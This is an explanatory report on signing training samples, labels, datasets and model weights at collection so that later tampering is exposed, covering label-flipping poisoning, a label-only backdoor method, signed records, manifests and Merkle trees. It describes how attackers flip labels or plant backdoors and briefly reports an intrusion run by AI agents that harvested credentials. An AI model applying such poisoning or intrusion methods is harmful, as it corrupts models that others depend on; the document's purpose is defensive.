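# Signing machine learning data and models when they are collected, to expose later tampering

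## Background: poisoned data, hashes, signatures and the timeline of an attack

Signing at collection helps protect the files that go into a machine learning system. Whoever gathers a file immediately makes a cryptographic record of it, and anyone who uses the file later can check it against that record. The check fails if someone has changed even one bit. These files are called *artifacts*, and they include training samples, their labels, whole datasets, and the weights of finished models (the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does).

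In a hypothetical example, a city wants a model to tell vehicles apart by sound. It records traffic at its junctions in March. In April its staff listen to the clips and label each one as car, truck or tram in a spreadsheet. In August somebody with access to the shared drive changes 48 of the labels from truck to car. The recordings and the number of rows in the spreadsheet stay the same. In October an engineer trains the model on the recordings and the altered labels.

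*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of edit. Dahme took about 9,600 clips from Melbourne intersections, relabelled 48 trucks as cars (0.5% of the set) and trained a small neural network on the result. The network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, yet its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as with correct labels. Trucks make up only 2.7% of the clips, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. In general, an attack that affects only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test data, whatever the model.

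The experiment was small. The training set held only about 182 trucks, so the 48 edits affected roughly a quarter of them, and Dahme tested a single architecture with three random seeds. Some of the numbers also seem inconsistent, since Dahme reports 192 relabelled trucks at the highest poisoning rate, more than the training set contained. The bound applies to other systems because it is arithmetic, but the 95.7% may not. A breakdown of errors by class would reveal the edit, as Dahme points out, at least if the attacker has not changed the test labels.

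### Poisoning

*Poisoning* means altering or adding training data, or altering a model, so that the model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The August edit is *label flipping*, which the 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* defines as selectively altering training labels without changing the data itself. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, while the model stays accurate on normal inputs.

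An attacker can install a backdoor by changing only the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes one such attack, named FLIP. The attacker trains some models on a copy of the dataset with the trigger stamped into part of the images, and records the path that training takes. The attacker then searches for a set of wrong labels on the clean images that would push an ordinary training run along the same path. The victim receives every image exactly as the collector took it, so the record has to cover the labels as well as the images to expose the attack.

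Opinions differ on how much poisoning to expect. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) judged poisoning an unrealistic threat for the average company. They looked for real cases in which the attacker lacked full knowledge of the victim's model and found none. They also argued that anyone who has to modify a lot of data could put the effort to better use elsewhere. Forty-eight spreadsheet cells are not a lot of data, so that last argument looks weaker now. But Raff and colleagues also noticed that the usual threat model has the attacker altering data the victim has already collected, and that a signature over each pair of sample and label would expose this with little effort. In this report, *retroactive tampering* means changing, adding or removing an artifact after its collection while passing it off as the original.

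### Why a checksum beside the file fails

A hash function H turns a file x of any length into a short value of fixed length, h = H(x). SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always has the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash as a given file, which for SHA-256 would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

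A published hash, or checksum, catches a damaged download. According to *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021), training data comes with "rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website" (MD5 is an older hash function). A hash posted this way does very little against an attacker, because anyone who can replace the file can also compute the new file's hash and post it on the website.

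*Trouble at Linux Mint — and beyond* (Corbet, 2016) recounts how intruders broke into the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, in February 2016 and pointed its download page at a malicious version. The project told users to compare MD5 checksums, which it published on an unencrypted page. A blog post, *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, objected that an attacker on the network could change those checksums as the page loaded.

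Practical attacks on MD5 produce two files with the same hash value only when the attacker crafts both, so the post also went too far in calling it easy to build a malicious file that matches a genuine one. Collected data is still at risk, because the attacker may be the person who supplies the sample. That person could give the collector a harmless file to hash, then replace it with a malicious file that has the same MD5 value.

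A hash exposes tampering if the attacker can't change it and somebody checks it. Codecov, which makes software testing tools, describes such a case in *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021). An attacker extracted a cloud storage key from a software image that Codecov had published, and used it to add malicious code to a script that customers downloaded. Codecov found out only when a customer noticed that the script's SHA-256 hash differed from the one on GitHub, a separate site that the stolen key gave no access to. Codecov says it had never properly documented how to make this comparison.

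### Signatures and collection records

With a digital signature, nobody has to keep the hash in a safe place. The signer generates two matching keys, a private key sk and a public key pk, and computes the signature s = Sign(sk, m) on a message m. Anyone can run Verify(pk, m, s), which accepts if s is a valid signature on exactly m under sk and rejects otherwise. The message and signature can be stored next to the file on the same untrusted disk. An attacker who doesn't have sk can overwrite all of them but cannot make a new signature that passes verification.

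A user who copies the public key pk from the same hacked page as the file is no safer than with a checksum, because the attacker can replace the key too. Users also have to check the signature. A reader commenting on Corbet's article pointed out that Linux Mint had published signatures, and concluded that the real problem was usability. According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025), software that checks signatures can test a component's integrity automatically before accepting it, and makes it harder for an attacker to impersonate a trusted publisher.

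The message to sign in this setting is the *collection record*, a statement of what the collector gathered:

m = (identifier, h, label, source, signer, claimed time)

The record for one of the traffic clips would hold the clip's number, the hash of its audio, the label "truck", the microphone that recorded it, the name of the person or organisation signing, and the date. The date is only a claim, because it comes from the signer's own clock. To check a clip, a user recomputes the hash of the audio, compares it with the recorded hash h, and verifies the signature on the record. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine learning artifacts, describes the same two operations for a user who obtains a signed file.

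### The timeline and its two gaps

What a collection record can expose depends on when the attacker acts. Five moments matter:

1. *Collection*: the sample, label or model comes into the collector's hands.
2. *Signing*: the collector signs the record.
3. *Alteration*: the attacker changes something.
4. *Verification*: a user checks the artifact against the record.
5. *Use*: the user trains on the data or runs the model.

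An alteration is detectable if it falls between signing and verification and the attacker lacks the signing key sk. If the attacker replaces the audio x with x′ and leaves the record alone, H(x′) differs from h and the comparison fails. If the attacker also edits the record to match, the old signature is invalid for the new message m′, and making a new one requires sk. Changing the label also invalidates the signature, because the label is part of m. If the attacker files another clip's genuine audio and record under this clip's number, the check fails because the identifier inside the record doesn't match that number.

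Hashes and signatures can only detect tampering. A file cannot be restored from its hash, so the user needs a clean copy to recover the original. If a sample and its record are both deleted, the records for the other samples will not show the loss. Detecting it requires a commitment to the dataset as a whole.

The guarantee also depends on the machines and institutions around it. Stokes and colleagues built an early system, VAMP, that signs datasets, software and models and checks them before training. They assume that the operating systems, software tools and certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for who owns each public key) are secure. These are strong assumptions, because an attacker who controls the training machine can switch the check off.

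Two stretches of the timeline have no protection. The first is between collection and signing. Any change to a file in this gap is recorded as part of the original, so later checks will not detect it. The gap is often longer for labels than for samples. The city could have signed its recordings in March, but the labels did not exist until April, and any edit made while they were unsigned in the spreadsheet would have left no trace. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with five other American and allied agencies, therefore recommends a digital signature on a dataset "at time of ingestion".

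The second gap lies between verification and use. If an engineer verifies the files on Monday and the training program reads them from disk on Thursday, the check won't detect changes made in between. Training also reads the same data many times. Stokes and colleagues therefore allow for checking the data in small batches during training as well as once at the start. Under the NSA guidance, the check should take place whenever a training run opens the database. If it fails, the operator should abort the run and audit the database.

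### Four attackers

It helps to sort attackers by what they can touch and when.

| Attacker | What they can touch | When | Does the collection record expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage attacker | Files in storage or in transit, and the records beside them, but no signing key | After collection | Yes, for any change between signing and verification |
| Web-host attacker | Whatever a web address listed in a dataset serves | Whenever they control the address | Yes, if the curator signed a hash of the original content |
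| Dishonest signer | Records, through a valid signing key that they hold or stole | As long as users accept the key | No, since a fresh record for the altered file passes |
| Source attacker | Samples or labels on their way to the signer | Before signing | No, since the record describes the bad version |

Codecov's intruder was a storage attacker. The stolen key gave access to the storage but could not sign files, so the intruder could not have forged a signature on the script, as long as the company kept its signing key elsewhere. Public hubs for models and datasets face the same threat. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intrusion run by AI agents had reached several of the company's internal clusters and harvested credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but a user who holds a signed record from the original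 publisher can check for tampering without relying on the company's word. The web-host attacker doesn't need to break in, since many datasets are lists of links and anyone can buy a web address that its owner has let expire.

The same person can be a different type of attacker depending on when they change the data and whether they hold a signing key. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists some realistic ways to corrupt labels without changing the raw data: a compromised labelling tool, an employee at a data provider with access to the label fields, and crowd workers under an attacker's control. The crowd workers are source attackers, because their wrong labels arrive before anyone signs. The employee is a source attacker when editing labels before they are signed, a storage attacker when editing them afterwards, and a dishonest signer if the job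 comes with a signing key. A dishonest signer can also backdate a signature. Stokes and colleagues warn that an adversary may have set the clock used to date it, so exposing a forged date requires evidence from outside the signer's control.

### Integrity and truth

A valid signature shows who signed which bytes, but not whether those bytes are harmless or the label is true. If an annotator hears a truck and writes "car", out of carelessness or for money, the signed record of that label will still verify.

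People who work on these schemes have long acknowledged their limits. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to stop anyone from training on one dataset and claiming to have used another, but acknowledges that this guarantees only that the data provided were the data used. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that the hash of a saved model authenticates the file but "reveals nothing about the process that produced it". The NSA guidance on signed metadata attached to images and other media quotes a warning that the metadata alone cannot show whether the content is true.

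Signing therefore doesn't expose poison added before the signature, but the record is still useful afterwards because it identifies the signer. If the city learns in November that somebody bribed one of its annotators, it can find the labels that person signed and have someone else listen to those clips again. This is a good reason to give each annotator their own key, since a key shared by all of them wouldn't show who signed which labels.

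## Signing a sample together with its label

Creating a collection record takes only a few lines of code, but small choices in that code determine which edits the signature will expose. In this example, an annotator has just labelled clip 412 of the traffic recordings as a truck.

### Making the record

The annotator's program starts with the hash of the audio, h = H(x). It has to hash the exact stored file, because saving the same recording in another format changes the bytes and therefore the hash. If the model will train on data derived from the recording, the record needs a hash of that data too. Dahme's network trains on spectrograms, which are pictures of how the energy at each pitch changes over time. An attacker could alter the spectrograms without changing the audio, so each entry in that system holds hashes of both. For lasting changes such as cropping or resizing an image, the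 NSA guidance recommends storing the result as a new entry and documenting the change.

Next the program adds the identifier, label, source, signer and claimed time. It should also add the document type, which is easy to forget. atproto's *Labels*, part of the specification for the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, describes signed labels for content moderation. The format has no field for the signature's purpose, and the specification warns that a signed label could also be valid in a different setting, such as a login token. A city that used one key for both its labels and its software releases would run a similar risk.

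The program then turns the fields into bytes and signs them. The verifier must produce exactly the same bytes, or an unaltered record will fail the check. Under atproto's rules, the signer and verifier both build the label without its signature, write it in a strict binary format that allows only one encoding, and hash the result with SHA-256. With DSSE, a general signing format that *package dsse* documents, the verifier doesn't have to rebuild the bytes. The signature covers the document type and the record's stored bytes, so the verifier can check those bytes before parsing them.

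If the data will stay in use for years, the signature scheme matters because a large quantum computer could break today's common schemes, and its owner could then forge records for old datasets. Dahme therefore uses ML-DSA-65, a 2024 US standard that should resist such computers, and the NSA guidance also recommends quantum-resistant signatures. Each ML-DSA-65 signature takes 3,309 bytes, which adds up to about 32 megabytes for 9,600 clips but more than three terabytes for a billion images. Very large collections therefore need one signature to cover many samples.

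### Why the label's signature has to cover the sample

Suppose the city signed the audio and the labels separately, with s₁ = Sign(sk, h) and s₂ = Sign(sk, label). Both signatures would verify, but neither would link a clip to its label. An attacker could copy the signed label "car" from any car clip and attach it to a truck clip. With one signed copy of each of the three labels, the attacker could relabel the whole dataset without the key.

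Adding the identifier to both messages helps, because a label signed for clip 412 then matches only audio signed as clip 412. But if two recordings share a number, say because the numbering restarts at each junction or somebody replaces a faulty recording, the attacker can choose which recording goes with which label. It is safer to put the hash of the audio in the same message as the label, as the collection record does.

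The city can sign each recording before it has a label. In March it can sign (412, h, source, signer, time), and in April the annotator can sign (412, h, "truck", source, signer, time). The second signature ties the label to that recording, and the first exposes changes made to the audio in the weeks before anyone listens to it.

In atproto, a label's content hash is optional. Without a hash, the label applies to whatever is at the address in the label, which makes sense for a moderator's warning about an account. In a training set, omitting the hash would let an attacker replace the audio and keep the signed label. Whole files carry a similar risk. The VAMP system of Stokes and colleagues allows data and labels to be stored in two files with separate signed manifests. Unless the manifests point to each other, a user who checks each one on its own could load old labels with new data.

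### Joining the fields without ambiguity

Suppose a dataset numbers its classes, and the program joins the fields without separators before signing. Sample 12 with label 3 becomes "123", and so does sample 1 with label 23, so the signature for the first pair is also valid for the second. An attacker could file the audio of sample 12 as sample 1 with label 23. The audio would still match its hash, and the signature would still verify. The attacker can only use labels that the digits allow and must remove the real sample 1, but doesn't need the key.

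Amazon made this mistake in its cloud services. *AWS signature version 1 is insecure*, a blog post from December 2008 by the developer of the backup service Tarsnap, explains how. Customers had to sign their requests, which consisted of names and values such as "foo=bar". The signing method joined the names and values with no separators, so "foo=bar" and "foob=ar" had the same signature. (Amazon used a keyed hash, for which both sides hold the same secret key, but a digital signature would have had the same flaw.)

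The post gives the example of a website that lets visitors tag documents and stores the tags with Amazon. An attacker submits a tag whose text is an instruction to change the document's owner, with the punctuation removed. The website signs the request as an ordinary tag. If the website sends it over an unencrypted connection, the attacker can copy the signature, put the punctuation back, and send Amazon a valid request to change the owner. Amazon took seven and a half months to release a corrected method, largely because it had to update its servers, documentation and many software libraries. A dataset is vulnerable to the same attack if its contributors choose their own file names.

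The usual remedy is to record the length of each field. *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines TupleHash, a hash function for lists of fields that puts each field's length in front of it. Sample 12 with label 3 therefore has a different hash from sample 1 with label 23. In a simplified version that counts characters, the first becomes "2:121:3" and the second becomes "1:12:23". DSSE also records lengths, but only for the document type and the whole record, so the fields inside the record still need a format that marks where each one ends.

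Dahme's system has no such marks. It computes each entry as

ℓ = SHA-256(id ‖ y ‖ h_wav ‖ h_feat)

where y is the label, h_wav and h_feat are the hashes of the recording and the spectrogram, and ‖ means joining end to end. (A Merkle tree then combines all the entries into a single hash.) The two hashes cause no trouble because they always have the same length, so their positions are known from the end of the string. The boundary between identifier and label is the weak point. If two pairs with different labels give the same string, the shorter label must be the ending of the longer one.

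The six classes in the experiment are car, tram, truck, bus, motorcycle and bicycle. None of these words ends with another, and single-digit codes would be safe too, so the problem doesn't arise in this dataset. But the formula is unsafe in general. With the labels "car" and "streetcar", a clip named "7street" and labelled "car" would have the same entry as the same clip named "7" and labelled "streetcar". Numbering more than ten classes would also make the formula unsafe, unless all the codes or all the identifiers have the same length. The entries also leave out the source, the annotator and the date, so they would not help anyone find the labels that a bribed annotator signed.

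### Checking the record

Months later, the training program can check clip 412 as follows:

1. Verify the signature on the record's exact bytes, using a public key from a trusted place.
2. Confirm that the document type is right and that this signer may label this dataset.
3. Confirm that the identifier is 412.
4. Hash the audio and compare the result with h.
5. Train with the label in the record.

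The fifth step is easy to get wrong. If the program checks the records but takes its labels from the spreadsheet, every check will pass and the attacker's August edit will still reach the model.

The signature also has to stay with the data. On a social network using atproto, services should verify a label when they receive it, but may strip the signature to save bandwidth before passing the label on to apps, most of which won't check signatures. But a training set may sit in storage for years after the first check, and without signatures nobody could detect an edit made during that time.

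### Correcting a label

Annotators make honest mistakes. Suppose the city finds in June that clip 412 was a tram. Editing the old record would invalidate its signature, so the person making the correction signs a new one that contains the hash of the old:

m′ = (412, h, "tram", source, new signer, new time, H(m))

The old record m stays where it is. Anyone can follow the hashes back from the newest record and see who changed the label and what it was before. This fits the rule in the NSA guidance that whoever revises the data should sign the revision.

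atproto handles changes without such a pointer. To withdraw a label, its creator signs a new one with the same subject and value, a mark that cancels it and a later date. Cancelling "spam" doesn't mean that the post is not spam, only that users should ignore the earlier label. If there are several versions, the dates decide which is current, although the specification itself warns that dates are not trustworthy. The hash pointer is better evidence of order because nobody can compute H(m) before m exists. It doesn't settle which correction counts when two people correct the same record in different ways, so the project needs a rule for that, such as asking a third annotator.

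The original record still verifies after a correction, so a storage attacker can delete the correction and bring back the mistake. Only a signed list of the current records would expose this. Dishonest signers can also disguise an attack as a series of corrections, but they leave evidence. If the August attacker had used a signing key, there would be 48 correction records changing labels from truck to car, all signed under one name and pointing to the original labels. The city could also require a second person to sign each correction.

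Replacing a signing key raises a similar problem. Under atproto, services are supposed to re-sign their old labels with the new key and keep the original dates. In a training set, a record with an old date and a new key would look like a backdated forgery, so it is better to keep the original signature alongside the new one.

### What is left for the attacker

Raff and colleagues asked what an attacker could still do if every pair of sample and label had a signature. They argued that the attacker would have to go after new data, and saw three ways to do it:

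- The attacker can alter an image before it reaches the labellers. They will give it the correct label, so the attack has to work in spite of that, which is harder.
- The attacker can get hired as a labeller and hand in wrong labels, enough of them to affect the model but not so many that somebody notices. This becomes more difficult if several people label each sample.
- The attacker can do both.

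In all three cases, they concluded, the older data stays sound and the defender can go back to it.

When each sample is signed together with its label, an attacker needs a signing key to change an old sample or label undetected. But an attacker without a key can still damage the dataset by deleting or duplicating pairs. For example, someone with access to the storage could delete every truck clip in the training set along with its record. The network would then be trained without any truck sounds, and all the remaining pairs would still verify. Copying some pairs many times would also pass the check. To detect either attack, the user needs to know which records belong in the dataset and how often each should appear.

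A defender can go back to older data only if they kept a copy, know which records are older than the attack (a signer's own clock can't prove this), and have reason to think the data was clean when somebody signed it. Raff and colleagues also mention going back to versions from before poisoning became a public threat. Researchers were already publishing poisoning attacks in 2012, so this would rule out most of the data in use today.

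Parts of the idea of signing a sample together with its label appeared before 2023. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* pointed out in 2020 that protecting sensor data all the way to the training set could stop attackers from adding poisoned samples, and VAMP tied labels to data with signed hashes in 2021. A 2023 paper reported finding no earlier discussion of signed pairs as a defence against poisoning. Its new contribution is an account of what the attacker can still do.

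### How much damage 48 labels can do

Dahme's experiment is useful here because it relies on exactly the kind of edit that signed pairs expose. The recordings come from a collection called MELAUDIS. About 8,100 of the 9,600 clips are cars, 600 are trams, and trucks, buses, motorcycles and bicycles have between 220 and 260 each. The simulated attacker can write to any unsigned file, picks the trucks to relabel at random and needs no knowledge of the network. Dahme tried three numbers of changed labels:

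| Labels changed | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

The limit of 2.7 percentage points on lost accuracy follows from the definition of overall accuracy, which is the sum of πa over all classes, where π is the class's share of the test set and a is the network's accuracy on that class. If an attack lowers the accuracy on trucks from a to a′ and affects nothing else, overall accuracy falls by π(a − a′), which cannot exceed π. The bound depends on the class's share of the test set, although Dahme states it in terms of the training set. Dahme also says it holds for any method of attack, but an attack that causes errors in other classes too can lower overall accuracy by more than π. Overall accuracy is a poor measure even without an attack, since a program that always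 answered "car" would score about 84%.

The 95.7% is harder to explain. After the 48 edits, about 134 trucks in the training set, or three quarters of them, still had the right label, so one would expect a network that had learned what a truck sounds like to keep answering "truck" most of the time. Dahme's explanation is that too few clean trucks remained for the network to learn the class, but changing twice as many labels made no difference.

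The accuracy figures are also odd. If the original network got most trucks right, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points, but the reported accuracy did not change. Perhaps the original network already mistook trucks for buses or trams, or accuracy on other classes rose by chance. Dahme doesn't report how many trucks the original network got right. The percentages would fit a test set with only 39 trucks, so this looks like a result about one weak classifier, and somebody should repeat the experiment with more trucks before relying on the number.

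Dahme also tried a backdoor. The attacker changed the labels of 48 trucks and stamped a 12×12-pixel white square into a corner of their spectrograms. The network then classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, whether or not they had the square. The square made no difference because the wrong labels were enough to cause the errors. For a rare class like trucks, protecting the spectrograms but leaving the labels unsigned would achieve very little.

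The paper proposes that each stage of the pipeline sign its output, and that the training program recompute the hash of the whole dataset before loading any of it. Dahme built the hash check, and it blocked training on an altered label file, as it was bound to do, since any change to the file changes the hash. Dahme did not test the defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows about it and tries to get around it.

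Such an attacker would probably edit the labels early, before the system computes its dataset hash. The system does this only after making the spectrograms, and by then the annotation files, which Dahme rates as highly exposed to label flipping, have existed for some time. Signing those files as soon as the annotators finish, as the design requires, would shorten the time they are unprotected. The attacker could also steal the key or disable the check.

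Although the paper concludes that only cryptographic defences are reliable, breaking down errors by class is worthwhile even for signed data, because it can reveal wrong labels that somebody signed.

### Is poisoning realistic?

Raff and colleagues calculate the risk of an attack as its probability times the loss it would cause. For poisoning, they set the loss high and the probability at about zero, so the risk is also about zero. They say these values rest partly on their own judgement. They also cite research in which poisoning often failed even in tests that favoured the attacker, and they argue that companies can guard against it by checking who labels their data and how. They surveyed eight reported real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the research organisation MITRE.

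The survey provides little evidence about poisoning. It leaves out attacks carried out by hand, including one described in the paper's own introduction, in which Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist messages. The two cases it lists under poisoning are a printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition and a badly configured server that exposed a company's training data. Neither involved changing training data. A missing truck class is also much harder to notice than a stolen file or a crashed server, so a lack of reported cases doesn't show that poisoning is rare.

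The estimate by Raff and colleagues also depends on sorting attackers by how much they know about the victim's model. That knowledge doesn't matter for label flipping, since Dahme's attacker needs only write access to the label file. Ordinary computer security determines whether an outsider or an employee can get that access. This doesn't show that such attacks are common, and the estimate may well be right for a small company with nothing worth attacking. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and they call an attack through such a supplier a realistic threat.

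The disagreement matters less for signing than for the defence they were arguing against, which is training a model to resist attacks. They estimate that this takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and such models are usually less accurate. Only a serious threat would justify that. Signing a label takes a fraction of a second and doesn't affect accuracy, so even a company that doubts anyone will ever poison its data has good reason to sign it.

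## Committing to a whole dataset

Suppose every traffic clip now has a signed record that ties its audio to its label. An attacker who can write to the storage but has no key can no longer alter a clip undetected, but can still decide which clips the network trains on.

### Attacks that use only valid records

If an attacker deleted every truck clip, anyone who counted the clips in each class would notice. A careful attacker might delete only the trucks recorded at night, or at one junction. A network trained on the remaining clips might then fail to recognize trucks after dark or at that junction, even though every record left in the folder would still pass verification.

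Copying a record gives it more weight in training, so an attacker can use copies to multiply the annotators' mistakes. If the annotators mistook six trucks for cars, copying each of those records 30 times would add 180 wrong labels, all with genuine signatures. A program that rejects repeated identifiers would stop this, unless the city had signed the same recording under several identifiers.

An attacker could also mix in records from another dataset signed with the same key, because the collection record doesn't name the dataset it belongs to. For example, the city might have run a pilot project that counted vans as trucks, or made a practice set with deliberate errors to test new annotators. Adding the dataset's name to every record keeps such records out, although a record from an older version of the same dataset would still pass.

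Finally, an attacker can move records between the training set and the test set. A breakdown of errors by class would reveal the August edit only if the test set contains trucks, so an attacker can hide the edit by moving all the truck clips into the training set. If the attacker instead copies test clips into the training set, the network scores well on clips it has already seen, and the engineer overestimates how well it works.

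### The signed manifest

To expose these changes, the curator (whoever assembles the dataset) has to sign a statement of what belongs in it, called a manifest. For the traffic clips, the manifest would give the dataset's name, version, and number of records, followed by one line per record with its identifier, its hash, and whether it is in the training set or the test set.

A user then checks that every listed record is present, that none appears more often than it should, and that no unlisted records are present. The last check is easy to forget. A program that only hashes each listed file will miss any files an attacker has added, and if the training program then loads the whole folder, it will train on them. It is safer for the training program to load only the files listed in the manifest.

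Stokes and colleagues built VAMP around manifests. Each manifest holds an identifier, the hashes, a description of the file's encoding, and pointers to the manifests of any files from which that file was made. If the city computes spectrograms from its recordings, the spectrograms' manifest can point to the recordings' manifest. A manifest can be inside the dataset file, next to it, or in a cloud database.

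VAMP hashes a small file as a whole. It splits a large file into fixed-length chunks and hashes each one, so that several processors can share the work and a failed check shows which chunk changed.

Fixed chunks cut through samples, which is awkward for a program that checks data while training. Neural networks usually train on minibatches, groups of perhaps 64 samples, so VAMP can store a hash for each minibatch instead. But engineers often don't know the best size in advance, so the manifest needs hashes for every size they might try. For 9,600 clips, that means 300 hashes for batches of 32, another 150 for batches of 64, and so on. The method also assumes that each batch keeps the same samples, though the order of the batches can change. Many training programs reshuffle individual samples on every pass, which makes the stored hashes useless. Hashing every sample separately avoids the problem.

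VAMP also writes each manifest, or its hash, to a ledger, a shared record that keeps the order of its entries. The ledger returns a receipt that users can check without contacting the ledger.

Stokes and colleagues also assume that the VAMP service, the manifest database and the ledger are secure. They call this reasonable because security was the main consideration in designing and running them. This argument is weak because many systems designed for security have failed. An intruder in the database couldn't rewrite a signed manifest, but could delete the newest one and leave an older one whose signature is also valid. The paper describes a working version on Microsoft's Azure cloud but gives no measurements of its own.

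### Manifests in an industry standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for attaching signed histories, called manifests, to photos and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites VAMP and applies the same format to datasets. A single-file dataset gets one manifest, and a dataset of many files gets a top-level manifest that covers them all. The guidance also describes manifests for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, because an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the split or even the order of the data. An outsider could then test statistically whether somebody had cherry-picked the parts.

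This guidance has editions for versions 2.2 and 2.3 of the specification, with the same chapters in both. The specification has since reached version 2.4, the version cited in C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026). According to the white paper, the manifest of an AI-generated image can refer to the hashes of the model's training dataset.

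C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, sets rules for the list of files in such a manifest. Each entry has a path and a hash. A checking program must reject the manifest if a listed file is missing or has the wrong hash, or if a path contains "..", which could lead outside the dataset's folder. But the list doesn't have to include every file in the folder, so C2PA warns that an adversary can add files without invalidating the manifest. The specification remedies this only for ZIP archives, by including in the manifest a hash of the archive's table of contents, which changes when somebody adds a file. For an ordinary folder, the training program has to refuse unlisted files itself.

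The guidance recommends this list as simple and efficient, but it also mentions training sets with trillions of items. At 32 bytes per hash, a list of a trillion files would take up 32 terabytes, not counting file names. Checking a single file would require the entire list, because the signature covers all of it.

The specification offers a partial solution by giving each folder its own manifest, with a top-level manifest that lists only the folders. With a billion files in 32,000 folders, checking one file would take two lists, each with about a megabyte of hashes. A Merkle tree continues this nesting until each list has only two entries.

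### A Merkle tree by hand

A real tree would use SHA-256, but a toy hash function with two-digit values is easier to follow. To combine a left value a with a right value b, it takes the last two digits of 3a + 7b. The bottom row of this tree holds the hashes of eight records, for clips 409 to 416:

```
                      34
             /                  \
           54                    96
        /      \              /      \
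      36        78          98        86
     /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
   24    52  37    81    26    60  95    43
   409  410  411  412    413  414  415  416
```

The hashes for clips 411 and 412 are 37 and 81. Since 3 × 37 + 7 × 81 = 678, the value above them is 78. Combining 36 and 78 gives 54, and combining 54 and 96 gives 34. The curator signs this top value, the *Merkle root*, together with the dataset's name, version and number of records.

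Suppose somebody now changes the label of clip 412 from truck to car, and the hash of its record changes from 81 to 19. The value above it becomes 44, because 3 × 37 + 7 × 19 = 244. The value above that becomes 16, and the root becomes 20. This doesn't match the signed root, 34, so the check fails. Deleting, adding or swapping records would change a real root in the same way. The root also depends on the order of the records, so the curator should use a fixed order, for instance by sorting the identifiers.

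The tree also lets a user check one record without seeing the rest. Suppose the user has only clip 412, its record and the signed root. The curator sends three values, 37, 36 and 96, called an *inclusion proof*, and notes which side each one belongs on. The user hashes the record to get 81, then combines 81 with 37 to get 78, 78 with 36 to get 54, and 54 with 96 to get 34. This matches the signed root, so the record belongs to the dataset. An attacker could easily find false values that also lead to 34 with the toy function, but this isn't feasible with SHA-256.

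Combining values in the tree requires the same care as combining the fields of a single record. If the program hashes records and pairs of hashes in the same way, an attacker can present a pair as though it were a record. The program can prevent this by putting one fixed byte in front of every record and a different one in front of every pair before hashing them.

An odd number of entries can also cause trouble, because some trees, including Bitcoin's, fill the gap by repeating the last entry. A dataset of seven clips ending with clip 415 would then have the same root as a dataset of eight made by adding a second copy of clip 415 to the end. Signing the number of records along with the root exposes the duplicate.

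### What it costs for a billion records

Each level of the tree has half as many values as the one below. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, a tree over a billion records has 30 levels, and an inclusion proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Doubling the dataset adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

The table compares signing every record with signing only the root. Ed25519 is a widely used signature scheme, and ML-DSA-65 is the quantum-resistant standard that Dahme chose for the traffic experiment.

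| For a billion records | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature on every record | 64 gigabytes | 3.3 terabytes |
| One signature on the root | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| Inclusion proof plus root signature, to check one record | 1,024 bytes | 4,269 bytes |

Building the tree takes about two billion hash computations, half for the records and half for the pairs. A user who trains on the whole dataset doesn't need inclusion proofs, which would add up to 960 gigabytes. It is simpler to hash all the records, rebuild the root and compare. The proofs are useful to someone who downloads part of the data or wants to settle a dispute about one sample.

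If the rebuilt root doesn't match the signed root, the user can find the altered record by asking the curator for the original values inside the tree. The user compares the two original values below the root with the rebuilt ones, follows the one that differs, and repeats this at each level, reaching the record after 30 steps. An untrusted server can supply the original values, because the user can check that they combine to give the signed root.

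But one signature on the root can't entirely replace the annotators' signatures, because those show who made each label and protect it until the curator signs.

As a compromise, each annotator can build a small tree at the end of each day and sign its root. The curator then adds these signed roots to the larger tree. With four annotators working for ten days, this takes 40 signatures instead of 9,600, and the city can still trace every label to the person who signed it.

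### Proving what is in a secret dataset

A company may want to keep its training data secret rather than publish a manifest. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it publish a short commitment to the data instead. The company could later prove that a particular item was or wasn't included, for example to answer a novelist who suspects that it trained on her book. Each item in the commitment can be a single sample or a whole dataset.

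A commitment that supports both kinds of proof is called an *accumulator*. Its main requirement is soundness, which means that nobody, including the company, can give a valid proof of inclusion for an item outside the set or a valid proof of absence for an item inside it.

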